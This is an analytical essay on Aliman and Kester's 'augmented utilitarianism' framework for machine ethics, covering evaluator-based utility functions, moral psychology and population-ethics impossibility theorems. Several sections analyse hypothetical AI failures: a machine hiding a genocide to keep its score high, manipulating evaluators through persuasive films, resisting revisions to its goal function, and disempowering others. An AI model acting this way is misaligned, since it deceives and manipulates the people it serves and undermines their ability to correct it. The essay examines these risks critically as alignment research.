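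The framework's third ingredient is a correction for bias. Psychologists distinguish *decision utility*, the value that a person's choices imply, from *experienced utility*, how good the result feels to the person living through it. The two can differ because people make systematic mistakes when they choose. Nobody can measure the experience of an event that hasn't happened, and people are bad at predicting how they will feel. Aliman and Kester therefore propose showing people future events in virtual or augmented reality and measuring their reactions.

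It is uncertain whether this would remove bias. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, showed schematic drawings of traffic scenes to 103 people, mostly students, and 3D animations of the scenes to another 101. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant various considerations were to what the car should do. In scenes with little risk of injury, the average rating for damage to the car was 3.8 with drawings and 3.1 with animations, while the rating for physical harm was slightly higher with animations. The presentation evidently matters, but the animations did not necessarily correct a bias. Only 50% of the animation group recognised the low-risk scenes as low-risk, compared with 60% of the group that saw drawings, and Gros and colleagues warn that too much emotion can distort judgement. The cause of the differences is also hard to isolate,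 because the groups took part about a year apart and the animations differed from the drawings in colour, depth and movement.

The experiment did not test the original proposal either. Aliman and Kester wanted to record how an event feels from the inside, and they blamed perverse instantiation partly on people who score outcomes from a distance. Gros and colleagues deliberately avoided virtual reality because they wanted participants to judge as detached observers. In the 2026 thesis, Gros concludes that immersive formats promote outcome-oriented reasoning, which would be a problem for a framework meant to capture more than outcomes. The animation study gives this conclusion mixed support, because in the dangerous scenes viewers of the animations also gave more weight to whether the pedestrian had caused the danger (3.55 compared with 3.12), which concerns conduct rather than outcomes.

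Fourth, a society using the framework revises its goal function at intervals, much as it holds elections. Aliman and Kester call this self-reflexivity. They call the cycle of setting a function, observing the results and revising it a *socio-technological feedback loop*. The society might change the weights after running better simulations, replace its measure of well-being in light of new research, or even drop well-being as the goal because of what people learn along the way.

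Finally, the framework combines considerations that rival moral theories treat separately. Aliman and Kester set this out in a table, which uses "experiencer" for the evaluator:

| Framework | Agent | Act | Outcome | Evaluator | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | Yes | | | | |
| Deontology | | Yes | | | |
| Consequentialism, including classical utilitarianism | | | Yes | | |
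| Augmented utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Virtue ethics* judges people by their character, so its entry is the agent. The other entries are just as rough. Hooker and Kim's deontology, for example, cannot identify an act without the agent's reasons, and it uses expected utility to choose between permissible plans. The last column also differs in kind from the rest, because science and technology are ways of improving a judgement, not features of the event. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) reprints the table without that column.

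In the bottom row, "combines" means only that a function may include terms for the agent's honesty, for breaking the law and for the injury. The row does not specify how many points to deduct for a lie compared with a broken arm, which is what the rival theories disagree about.

### Scoring how an outcome came about

Aliman and Kester justify the move from U(s') to U_x(s, a, s') with a principle from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. According to W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, "only variety can destroy variety". A controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. For example, a thermostat that can only turn on the heating can't cool a room on a hot day. People often judge two events differently even when they end the same way, so a function of the end state alone has too little variety to match their judgements.

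*Requisite Variety* treats this as a security problem. An attacker who knows that a function ignores acts can construct an event that scores highly even though most people would find it appalling. The only defence is to include more of what people respond to in the function. But Ashby's law establishes only that the function must be able to distinguish the cases, and a function with more variables may do that and still score them wrongly.

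*Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (2022) independently reaches a similar conclusion about single states. A robot that gets utility for having rescued a baby from a pond could get it by pushing the baby in first. A human would expect blame for the push and no reward for the rescue, so the robot needs a function that combines several states in some less obvious way. The paper adds that even these more complex functions fail to meet some fairly simple requirements.

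Scoring transitions does not automatically solve the baby problem, because the push and the rescue are two separate transitions. If the push scores −8 and the rescue +10, a machine that adds up its scores gains 2 points every time it throws the baby in and pulls it out. A designer could lower the score for pushing, or could include in the starting state the fact that the robot caused the danger, so that rescuing its own victim earns nothing. Either solution is compatible with the formula, but the designer has to add it. Much therefore depends on what the description of a state contains. The agent has no symbol of its own in U_x(s, a, s'), so information about who is acting, and why, also has to go into the state or the act. By 2022, Aliman and Kester were describing utility functions as integrals over time, which could cover a whole episode.

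### The evaluator's formula

Aliman and Kester obtain the score that an evaluator x gives to a transition in two steps. With M for x's mental state, these are

M = m_x((s, a, s'), B_x, P_x, E_x)

U_x(s, a, s') = v_x(M)

The symbols have these meanings:

- (s, a, s') is the transition, which the evaluator imagines or watches in a simulation.
- B_x stands for signals from the evaluator's own body, such as a racing heart or an empty stomach.
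- P_x is the evaluator's past experience.
- E_x is what the evaluator's senses pick up from the surroundings.
- m_x is the function that turns all of these into a mental state.
- v_x turns the mental state into a number.

Aliman and Kester assume that B_x, P_x and E_x stay the same while x is judging, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Over longer periods all three change, so a fuller version of the function, U_x((s, a, s'), t), also depends on time. This is one reason to revise goal functions periodically.

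In an invented example, an automated car has stopped across a solid line, against a dented parked car, and a pedestrian is standing unhurt on the pavement. The car may have swerved across the line to avoid hitting the pedestrian, who was in the road and then stepped back onto the pavement. Or the pedestrian may never have left the pavement, and the car crossed the line to save two seconds on a bend.

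Two evaluators, Ada and Bram, watch a simulation of each. Ada was once hit by a car, and a stranger wrecked Bram's parked car last year, so their P terms differ. A researcher records each mental state as pleasantness, from −10 to 10, and arousal, from 0 to 10. For both evaluators, v is the pleasantness score.

| | Swerving to avoid the pedestrian | Cutting the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | pleasantness 4, arousal 8; U = 4 | pleasantness −3, arousal 3; U = −3 |
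| Bram | pleasantness −2, arousal 6; U = −2 | pleasantness −8, arousal 7; U = −8 |

Any function of the form U(s') has to give both transitions the same score, since they end in the same state. But Ada and Bram both score swerving higher than cutting the bend, though they disagree about how good or bad each one was. Ada feels relief at the swerve, while Bram still minds the dent.

The example also shows how much the scores depend on v_x. Aliman and Kester call it a scientifically determined transformation that the evaluator chooses, and they do not define it further. If v subtracted arousal from pleasantness, on the theory that stress is bad, Ada's score for the swerve would fall from 4 to −4 and her score for cutting the bend from −3 to −6. The swerve would still score higher, but the gap would shrink from 7 points to 2. A machine that weights these scores by probability could then act differently,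 even though Ada's mental states were the same.

For events in a simulator, there is a more direct measurement. Aliman and Kester, in *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, introduce the idea of "artificially simulated future instant utility", meaning how pleasant each moment of a simulated future event feels to the person experiencing it. In *Requisite Variety*, they add these moments up. For one evaluator, the total is

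∫ I_x(t) dt, from t = t₀ to t = T

where I_x(t) is how pleasant or unpleasant x feels at time t, t₀ is when the simulation starts and T is when it ends. They then add the totals for everyone who takes part. They intend the result as a check on a goal function before anyone installs it in a machine.

Suppose Ada watches a ten-second film of the swerve. Her pleasantness is −5 for the first four seconds, while the car is heading for the pedestrian, and 6 for the remaining six. The integral is 4 × (−5) + 6 × 6 = 16. If the film had stopped after four seconds, the total would have been −20, and five more seconds of relief at the end would have raised it to 46. The score therefore depends heavily on where the editor cuts the film. How pleasant an event is to watch also differs from how good it is. For example, a film of somebody repaying a debt might bore everybody and score close to 0.

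Aliman and Kester call their formula naive and point out that nobody could watch a film of every transition a machine might bring about. They replace it with weighted sums of measurable features and combine these across society. This makes the function usable, but a weighted sum is much simpler than a model of a mental state.

### The psychology behind the formula

The terms B, P and E come from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. According to the theory, the brain's main task is to anticipate what the body will need. To do this, it constructs mental states from bodily signals, sensory input and past experience, and it constructs moral judgements in the same way as anger or fear. The theory rejects the popular picture of an old, emotional part of the brain fighting a newer, rational part. People are aware of their bodily signals mostly as *core affect*,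 a general feeling that varies in pleasantness and arousal. Pleasantness is the quantity in the integral.

Aliman and Kester infer that every moral judgement involves affect, though not necessarily a distinct emotion such as disgust, and that a utility function without affective variables may fail to match people's intuitions. This inference has a gap, because something can be necessary for every moral judgement, as oxygen is, without belonging in a goal function. The case for including affect depends on whether differences in affect change verdicts about the same event, and by how much. In practice, researchers have largely left out the B term. Participants in the animation study rated ten attributes, including physical harm, legality and time delay, but none describes the evaluator's body. *Moral programming* suggests supplying machines with live bodily signals from the people around them,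 and notes that this would carry costs and privacy risks.

According to *dyadic morality*, a theory by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, people compare an event with a mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable "patient", meaning whoever is on the receiving end. The more closely the event fits the template, the more immoral it seems. The judgement combines a broken norm, a negative feeling and perceived harm. In one of the pair's studies, how quickly people called an act immoral predicted how quickly they called it harmful. The evaluator only has to perceive the harm, which is how Schein and Gray explain why people who share the template can disagree about morality.

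Changing attitudes to health fit this account. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* describes how people long regarded smoking as a personal choice and morally condemned it only once it became clear that second-hand smoke harms children. Both sides of the vaccination debate also appeal to harm, since supporters argue that vaccines prevent disease and some opponents argue that they cause autism. These examples do not establish whether the perception of harm or the disapproval comes first, because a person who already disapproves of something may start looking for a victim. The nineteenth-century doctor Adam Clarke wrote that masturbation had done more damage to humanity than plague or war, and the belief in harm may have been as much a result of disapproval as a cause of it.

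The main rival view is that harm is only one of several moral concerns. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes stories about acts such as consensual incest that researchers had "carefully written to be harmless". People condemned the acts anyway. Such results helped inspire *moral foundations theory*, which treats harm as one of five foundations of morality. Defenders of the harm-based view can reply that the acts seemed harmless to Western psychologists but not necessarily to the people judging them. For example, the same review describes Brahmins in India who believe that impure acts after a death could condemn the dead person to purgatory. But if any condemned act can count as harmful to someone in some sense, the harm-based view becomes hard to refute.

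There is stronger evidence for the simpler claim that moral judgements depend on the evaluator and the parties involved. *Does it matter who harmed whom* compares judgements of physical harm in Brazil, China, Korea, Romania, the United Kingdom and the United States. The baseline in its statistical model is a Brazilian participant judging harm by one insider to another, with an estimated wrongness of about 92 points. The estimate is about 4 points higher if an outsider harms an insider and 2 points lower if both are outsiders. The differences between countries are mostly larger, with scores almost 16 points lower in China and 7.5 points lower in the United States. Country and the other factors in the model account for 13% of the variation in wrongness scores, and adding stable differences between individual participants raises this to 41%. These results support including the evaluator in the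 function, but a single function for all Brazilians would miss many of the differences between them.

The *agent-deed-consequence model*, by Veljko Dubljević and colleagues, corresponds most closely to the framework's table. It holds that a moral judgement combines separate intuitions about the person acting, the act and its consequences. According to Aliman and Kester (2022), experiments support this combination, and Dubljević and colleagues take it to explain why virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism each appeal to people, but not to show that any of these theories is true. Ordinary driving may still require separate evidence. *NCSU researchers ditch 'trolley problem' to help autonomous vehicles make moral decisions* (James, 2023) describes an experiment designed to collect judgements about more realistic driving decisions than the usual choice of whom to kill.

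*Moral programming* also cites a theory in which moral judgement is a kind of categorisation and does not always involve harm. The framework is compatible with both sides of this disagreement because the only psychological assumptions behind U_x(s, a, s') are that people respond to more than outcomes and that they differ from one another. An evaluator who condemns a victimless impurity can give it a weight like anything else. More recent versions rely more heavily on Schein and Gray. In 2024, Gros and colleagues made minimising harm central to the framework, which leaves out part of what people care about if moral foundations theory is right. They recover some of it by defining "moral harm" broadly enough to include damage to rights and societal values.

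### Four slots and an empty scaffold

The 2022 chapter starts from a practical difficulty. A car's cameras and sensors deliver a continuous stream of data, with nothing to mark where one morally relevant event ends and the next begins. Aliman and Kester call this the *moral chunking problem* and compare it to an infant's task of picking out words in a stream of speech. Their solution is to look for the smallest set of elements that could accommodate most of the moral frameworks a society might choose, since needless variables cost computing power. They settle provisionally on four, which serve as slots for the user to fill:

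| Slot | What a user could enter | In the car example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiver (the evaluator) | culture, health, life history | Bram's car was wrecked last year |
| Agent | character, intentions, human or machine | an automated car is driving |
| Action | rules kept or broken | the car crosses a solid line |
| Patient | effects on whoever is on the receiving end | the pedestrian is unhurt |

All the slots are optional. A utilitarian can fill in the patient and leave the rest empty, a deontologist can use only the action, and somebody who thinks that morality depends on relationships can start with the perceiver. Some entries are less obvious, such as whether the agent is a machine. One study found that people considered crashes involving self-driving cars more severe than similar crashes involving human drivers, whatever the cause. Another such entry is the language in which people hear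 about an event, because they tend to judge it with more detachment in a second language.

The 2022 version replaces the 2019 table's outcome column with a slot for the patient. This brings the framework closer to dyadic morality but makes some outcomes harder to place. When Gros and colleagues asked participants what was missing from their list of attributes, people in both groups suggested sustainability and damage to the surroundings. These are outcomes, and they fit the patient slot only if a river or a roadside can count as a patient.

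Aliman and Kester let a user fill in the empty scaffold in several formats, including written rules, a utility function or a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts and the relations between them. For a household device, the owner could choose the entries, perhaps starting from a selection offered by the designer. For cars on public roads, they want the law to constrain the choice wherever possible. They also require the entries to be free of known formal inconsistencies. They advise against classical utilitarian functions for machines that make high-stakes decisions because of certain impossibility theorems.

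Aliman and Kester leave the values open partly because they think that anyone can be wrong about morality. They take this from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white. By the same reasoning, nobody can prove that a moral starting point is correct, so a society should choose a reasonable one, test it and expect to change it. Aliman and Kester object to giving the machine several moral theories with a probability for each and letting it resolve the uncertainty, because present-day machines can only choose among the options they have, whereas people facing a moral problem sometimes invent a new one. If the theories conflict in a serious case, Aliman and Kester want the machine to ask a human.

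The more recent work on cars specifies some of the values that the framework left open. Gros and colleagues make harm central and draw their attributes partly from *principlism*, an approach from medical ethics based on four principles: respecting people's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. They still call the framework non-normative because society defines the attributes and weights, but the people who set the weights now start from a list of attributes that ethicists helped to write.

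### Whether it is still utilitarianism

*Moral programming* traces the name "augmented utilitarianism" to the framework's starting point. Aliman and Kester began with classical utilitarian functions and asked whether mathematical functions for ethics would inevitably cause problems or whether a better kind was possible. They kept the utility function and expanded the range of factors it could include.

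The 2019 papers give the name more support than that, because they rewrite Bentham's principle instead of discarding it, propose well-being as the goal, and assume a machine that maximises expected utility. Aliman and Kester even argue in *Transformative AI Governance* that people have to specify their ethical conceptions within a "consequential framework". The integral of pleasantness is close to Bentham's idea, since it treats pleasure as a quantity to add up over time and across people. *Types of Utilitarianism* lists hedonism as one of two claims that distinguish classical utilitarianism from other versions, so in this respect the framework looks more classical than much modern utilitarianism.

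However, utilitarian theories also share consequentialism, welfarism, impartiality and aggregationism, and augmented utilitarianism requires none of them. An act can lower the score even if the outcome is the same, a solid line can count although it has no well-being, and an evaluator can give less weight to outsiders. Aliman and Kester do sum over people, but they add up the scores of everyone who judges, whereas utilitarians add up the well-being of everyone affected. Bentham would count the pedestrian's pain, but the integral counts how Ada and Bram feel while they watch, so the pain affects the total only if it upsets them.

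Using a utility function does not make the framework utilitarian. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, utility functions can also express rule-based ethics. Aliman and Kester say they are not trying to *consequentialise* other moral theories, which means rewriting them as rankings of outcomes. They also distinguish their framework from agent-relative consequentialism, a normative theory on which the value of an outcome can depend on who is acting. In their framework, value depends on who is judging, and it does not imply anything about what the agent ought to do.

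The name "augmented utilitarianism" suits the first paper, which suggested well-being as the goal, better than it suits the resulting framework, which a strict Kantian could fill in with their own values. It also makes the framework easy to confuse with utilitarianism, the misunderstanding that Aliman and Kester most want to avoid. The 2022 chapter warns against this confusion in both its abstract and its list of key concepts.

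## Does adding the evaluator remove the paradoxes of utilitarianism?

Aliman and Kester also separate their framework from utilitarianism for a technical reason. They claim that a function that scores transitions from an evaluator's point of view avoids two problems that affect functions of outcomes alone. The first is perverse instantiation, as when a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces. The second comes from *population ethics*, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Theorems in this field show that every ranking of such outcomes has at least one consequence that most people find unacceptable.

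### Goals taken literally

Aliman and Kester take further cases from Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, each starting with a short, well-meant goal. A machine told to make people happy implants electrodes in their brains or lobotomises every man, woman and child. If the goal is to make all people happy, it kills everyone, because then no unhappy people remain.

A better measure of well-being, such as PERMA, would help with the electrodes and the lobotomies but not with the killing, since "all people flourish" is also true of a world with no people. It also wouldn't rule out the secret genocide, because the few survivors would all flourish, unaware of what happened.

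Goals based on averages and goals based on totals go wrong in different cases. Suppose 8 billion people have an average well-being of 5, and 100 million of them are at 9. Secretly killing all the others raises the average from 5 to 9 but lowers the total from 40 billion to 0.9 billion. A machine that maximised the utilitarian sum would therefore reject both this genocide and the killing of everyone, which lowers the total to 0. These two cases count against goals stated in terms of averages or "all people", not against classical utilitarianism. But if the sum covers only the people in the final state, it favours secretly killing all 8 billion and replacing them with 8 billion people at 6.

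Aliman and Kester blame the perspectival fallacy. When designers call such a result "perverse", they express present feelings that they left out of the function, which is why the two disagree. Their remedy is to have evaluators imagine the whole transition, including the killing, and to score it by their reactions.

This works for the secret genocide only if the evaluators know about it. A machine that maximised how good people felt as events unfolded could keep its score high by hiding the genocide. The evaluators therefore have to judge a full description or simulation beforehand, which is what Aliman and Kester intend.

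However, much of the protection comes from scoring the act rather than adding the evaluator. A designer who consulted nobody could get the same verdict by giving killing a very low score. Nobody can simulate every transition, so in practice the machine will use a weighted list of features, which it can follow as literally as any other goal. If the list penalises killing but does not mention letting people die, the machine could allow an epidemic it was able to stop.

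### Many people with lives barely worth living

The best-known problem for the utilitarian sum is what Derek Parfit named the *repugnant conclusion*. Suppose one policy leads to population A, with 10 billion people at a welfare of 100, and another to population Z, with 10,000 billion people at a welfare of 1. A welfare of 0 means a life with nothing good or bad in it, so lives in Z are just worth living. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) illustrates such lives with Parfit's picture of potatoes and Muzak. A's total welfare is 1,000 billion and Z's is 10,000 billion, so Z is better according to the sum. However happy the lives in A are, a large enough population at a welfare of 1 has a higher total.

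Several formulas avoid this conclusion, but Arrhenius shows that each has other objectionable consequences. Yew-Kwang Ng multiplies average welfare by a number that rises more and more slowly as the population grows. In one version of the formula, the first person adds 1 to this number, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on. Suppose one person exists, with a welfare of 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a score of 2.71 × 34, or about 92. Adding one person at −1 instead gives 1.9 × 49.5, or about 94. The formula therefore ranks adding one person whose life is worse than nothing above adding two people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius calls this the *sadistic conclusion*.

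Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. With a critical level of 2, every person in Z counts as −1, so A ranks far above Z. But adding ten people at 1 lowers the total by 10, while adding one person at −5 lowers it by only 7, so the sadistic conclusion returns.

Theodore Sider's formula orders people from happiest to least happy, counts the first person's welfare in full, and gives each later person's welfare less weight than the one before. If each weight is half the previous one, two people with welfare of 10 score 15, while one person at 16 and another at 2 score 17. The second pair scores higher even though it has less total welfare and divides it less equally, which is why Sider does not advocate the formula.

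### A theorem about every ranking

Arrhenius proved that no cleverer formula will do. The theorem covers every *welfarist axiology*, meaning a ranking of all possible populations, from better to worse, that depends only on people's welfare. The ranking must be *complete*, so that of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other. It must also be *transitive*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. No such ranking satisfies all six of these conditions:

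- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing ones, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- **Minimal non-extreme priority.** For some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.
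- **No repugnant conclusion.** Some perfectly equal population of very happy people is at least as good as every population, however large, whose lives are only just worth living.
- **No sadistic conclusion.** If the existing people are unaffected, adding people with negative welfare is never better than adding people with positive welfare.
- **No anti-egalitarian conclusion.** A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare, where that average is positive.

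The maximin rule, which ranks populations by their worst-off member, satisfies five of the conditions. It violates only the priority condition, because it lets one slightly unhappy life outweigh any number of blissful ones.

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) presents a simpler theorem from an unpublished book by Arrhenius. Four populations with invented numbers show how the theorem's four conditions conflict.

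| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 billion at 101, and 1,990 billion others at 1 |
| B | 2,000 billion people at 2 |
| C | 2,000 billion people at 3 |

A+ is at least as good as A, because everyone in A gains and the added lives are worth living. B is at least as good as A+, because it replaces extreme inequality with equality and has a higher total. C is better than B, because everyone is better off. By transitivity, C is better than A. But the remaining condition requires some population with very high welfare, here A, to be at least as good as any population with very low welfare, including C. No transitive ranking can satisfy all four judgements.

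### Eckersley's case against utility functions

A goal function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks all outcomes completely and transitively. Any goal function that compares populations must therefore violate at least one of Arrhenius's conditions. A machine that maximises the function will act on the violation whenever its options include the relevant outcomes. Eckersley concludes that a machine making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a goal function in the strict sense.

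Eckersley's argument concerns autonomous weapons, tools that assess defendants' risk of reoffending, software that allocates doctors' time, and open-ended systems that act without their designers' input. Eckersley does not have cars in mind, because a car rarely faces a choice between disasters that it can foresee but could not have avoided. Some public bodies already use the kind of measure Eckersley criticises. Britain's National Health Service, for example, values life-years by their quality, and Eckersley holds that the theorems apply to this measure too.

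Learning the function from people does not avoid the problem. The learned function still outputs numbers, and the people who train it will reproduce the conflict when they compare pairs of outcomes. A designer could give up one of the conditions, as some philosophers do, but Eckersley considers this irresponsible while there is no consensus on which one.

The claim that these functions are dangerous now is less well supported than the theorem, because the proof does not show where a given function will go wrong. The utilitarian sum prefers a population at welfare level 1 to population A only if it has more than 1,000 billion members, and no hospital can create a population that large. Eckersley replies that the same tensions already affect small decisions, and that people can make chains of decisions with bad results, but he does not work through a case. The argument is more convincing for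 a very powerful machine, because it searches a much wider range of outcomes for the highest score and is therefore more likely to reach the extremes where the function fails.

### The reply and its premises

Aliman and Kester agree with much of this. In *Transformative AI Governance*, Aliman and Kester accept that the theorems are sound, and in *Requisite Variety* they agree that the functions these theorems cover are a safety risk. They deny that the theorems cover their own functions. Their reasoning rests on four premises:

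1. The paradoxes arise because classical functions score outcomes alone.
2. These functions leave out the reactions of the people who are doing the ranking.
3. Including those reactions lowers the score of the repugnant option.
4. The theorems apply only to rankings of populations, and a function of transitions and evaluators is not such a ranking.

The utilitarian sum does leave out the evaluators' reactions, since it has no term for them. The other premises are more doubtful.

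Aliman and Kester say in a footnote that Arrhenius's result also applies to non-consequentialist frameworks such as deontology, which suggests that theories that judge acts face the paradoxes too and that scoring outcomes is not the only cause. *The paradoxes of future generations and normative theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) asks whether the paradoxes disappear when a theory states what people ought to do instead of which population is better. There is reason to doubt that they would, because the judgements about A, A+, B and C are about as plausible when they concern what to choose as when they concern what is better.

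Whether people's reactions lower Z's score below A's depends on how the function counts them. Suppose the score is the welfare of the future population plus the reactions of 10 billion present evaluators. Z leads A by 9,000 billion, so the average evaluator's reaction to Z would have to be more than 900 units worse than their reaction to A, and 900 units is nine times the welfare of a whole life in A. Simply adding the evaluators' reactions to the sum is therefore unlikely to reverse the result.

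Aliman and Kester's formula replaces the sum with the evaluators' reaction. If the evaluators prefer A, the function ranks A higher. But the 10,000 billion people in Z then count only to the extent that 10 billion others care about them. Eckersley warns that pooling the preferences of people who already exist could lead to a "dictatorship of the present". If today's evaluators were indifferent to misery two hundred years from now, the function would assign no value to preventing it.

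The version of the framework that adds up pleasantness over time can reproduce the repugnant conclusion. Suppose Ada watches a ten-second film about life in A at a pleasantness of 9 and a thousand-second film about life in Z at 0.1. The totals are 90 for A and 100 for Z, so Z ranks higher. *Puzzles for Everyone* describes the same problem within a single life, where an enormous number of barely pleasant moments would add up to more than a century in utopia. Even if all the films were equally long, the totals would still grow with the size of the audience, so a huge society of barely pleased viewers would outscore a small delighted one.

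### One evaluator still ranks populations

The claim that the theorems do not apply is the most important of the four premises. It can be tested on a case with one evaluator, Ada, one time, one starting state and one act whose result is uncertain. The possible results differ only in who exists and how well off they are. Ada's function assigns each result a number, so it ranks the populations completely and transitively. If it covers all the populations in Arrhenius's proof, it violates at least one of the six conditions, even though the ranking comes from Ada's mental states rather than from a moral theory.

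Arrhenius considers a similar attempt to avoid the paradoxes by adding other values, such as liberty or what people deserve. The answer is to compare only populations that are equal in those respects. The same answer works for lawbreaking, genocide and the evaluator's mood. A function with more variables can treat more cases differently, but it still has to rank the cases in which the added variables are equal.

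However, the theorem is a weaker objection to a descriptive framework than to a moral theory. The conditions seem true, so a moral theory that violates one of them seems false, but a model of Ada only has to match her judgements. If she accepts the repugnant conclusion, her function can record that, and the theorem is no objection to it. But if she makes all four judgements about A, A+, B and C, no function of the form U_x(s, a, s') can represent them as a single ranking of results, because they form a cycle, which a numerical ranking cannot contain. Any function fitted to her judgements will get at least one wrong, and the person fitting it will have to decide which.

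### A society that prefers its own size

Aliman and Kester give an example that this test does not cover. They imagine a present society, Z₀, about as large as Z and with the same low welfare. People in a small, happy society may find a policy leading to Z repugnant, while people in Z₀ may find a policy leading to A repugnant because the transition might involve dying out or even genocide.

Suppose people in A score staying as they are at 5 and changing to Z at −8, while people in Z₀ score staying as they are at 3 and changing to A at −9. These scores are consistent as judgements about transitions, but as judgements about populations they contradict each other, because A is better than Z in the first case and worse in the second. Arrhenius's theorem does not rule out this pattern, so to this extent Aliman and Kester are right that their functions are not simply rankings of populations.

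The example is less helpful for deciding which population to aim for. Suppose Z₀ could shrink to A over many generations because people chose to have fewer children. If its residents no longer objected, they had been objecting to the deaths, which would not show that they considered Z the better population. If they still objected, they would be favouring the existing size as such, and the future that a machine ranked best would depend on when somebody installed it. A medium-sized society that must choose between a policy leading to A and one leading to Z has only one starting point, so its evaluators rank both results from there, and the theorem applies again.

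Another drawback of judgements that depend on the starting point is that a series of approved steps can lead to a result the original evaluators would reject. Suppose everyone scores a change by how much they gain or lose, and the machine adds up the scores of the people alive at the time. Going from A to A+ gives each of the original 10 billion people a gain of 1, so they approve. Going from A+ to B costs each of them 99, or 990 billion in total, but the 1,990 billion people added in A+ gain 1 each, so the total is positive. Everyone gains from going from B to C. But each member of the original society would lose 97 by going straight from A to C, so they would have rejected that change.

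Regular revisions of the goal function would not prevent this, because the newcomers would take part in the second revision. A better solution is to score the whole sequence in advance. This fits the later version of the framework, in which Aliman and Kester describe functions as integrals over time. The original evaluators could then reject A+ because of what it leads to. But scoring the sequence in advance requires the machine to foresee the later steps, and it gives the original society a veto over the choices of everyone who comes later.

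### Changing the evaluators instead of the world

A machine whose score depends on people's reactions can raise the score by changing the people. Suppose Ada and her neighbours would give a plan −8 today but 6 after a year of persuasive films. A machine that maximises the score they give at the end of that year has a reason to show them the films. Bostrom's electrodes do the same thing more crudely, by raising pleasantness directly.

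In *Requisite Variety*, Aliman and Kester recommend making goal functions richer while also trying to reduce the variety of people's moral judgements. They imagine a stable society in which everyone has a high level of well-being. Its members would have more similar experiences, surroundings and bodily states, so their moral intuitions might converge and become easier to model. Aliman and Kester hope that adopting this society as a goal will become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They want agreement to result from well-being, but a machine that scores higher when people agree has an incentive to produce agreement by any available means, including manipulation.

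One reply is to have the evaluators, as they are now, score the entire transition, including the films. Today's Ada would presumably give a low score to a plan that manipulates her into liking it. This removes the machine's incentive to change her, but it also gives the machine a reason to prevent revisions to its goal function, on which the framework depends. A revised function might make the machine do things that score badly by the current one.

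Aliman and Kester also allow a society to constrain the function with legal rules, which could forbid manipulation. Someone would then have to define manipulation precisely enough to distinguish it from honest persuasion. Aliman and Kester suggest checking an installed function by how satisfied society is with the system over time, but this would not expose successful manipulation, because the manipulated people would report that they were satisfied. Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) is about the corresponding problem for a single person, who has to make decisions now although their values will change later.

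### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley would make the ranking less definite instead of adding variables to the function. One way is to use a *partial* ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any circle of conflicting judgements must stay open. If the machine left only A and C unranked, it would still judge C better than B, B at least as good as A+, and A+ at least as good as A, so by transitivity C would be better than A.

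The alternative is to give each possible ranking a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or higher. In general, for a circle of n conditions, at least one must be 1/n or higher. Eckersley suggests that the machine should choose the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next option's by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the machine would act if the probabilities were 70% and 30%, but ask if they were 55% and 45%.

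Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended goals and no uncertainty about them will almost always try to disempower others, whereas agents with uncertain goals will do so only if the others threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley supports this conjecture with an analogy to totalitarian politics but does not prove it.

There is also a descriptive reason to leave comparisons open. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, suggest that people have no universal common currency of value for comparing their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable. If Ada has no settled view on whether A is better than C, a partial ranking describes her more accurately than a formula that must assign each a number.

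Arrhenius is less optimistic about partial rankings. His 2000 theorem requires a complete ranking, but anyone who thinks that only welfare matters, and that one person's welfare is comparable with another's, has to explain why a small happy population and a large drab one are not comparable. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* also presents a theorem that needs weaker assumptions about the ranking. Leaving some comparisons open therefore does not guarantee avoiding every impossibility result of this kind.

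Aliman and Kester accept partial rankings if the machine has to consult a human about the cases the ranking leaves undecided. They object to probabilities when the machine resolves the uncertainty, which they compare to throwing crooked dice. In their view, letting the machine do this makes already doubtful models vaguer, leaves it unclear who is accountable, and excludes the public from the decision. The objection is strongest against another rule that Eckersley mentions, which picks at random among the options sufficiently likely to be best. It is weaker against the rule with a margin, which also refers close cases to a human. Even the random rule need not leave accountability unclear if a legislature sets and publishes the probabilities.

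Aliman and Kester's other proposed alternative, a weighted sum of several moral theories, does not avoid the theorems, although they suggest it does. The sum still gives every outcome one number, and Eckersley points out that any fixed exchange rate between average and total welfare fails at some scale. For example, suppose the score is average welfare plus one point for every 1,000 billion units of total welfare. A scores 101 and Z scores 11. But 200,000 billion people at a welfare of 1 would score 201, so the repugnant conclusion returns with a larger population.

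Consulting a human also takes time. A hospital can wait for a committee to decide an open case, but the car on the narrow street has to brake or cross the line immediately. If its function doesn't determine which, the designers need to have chosen a default beforehand.

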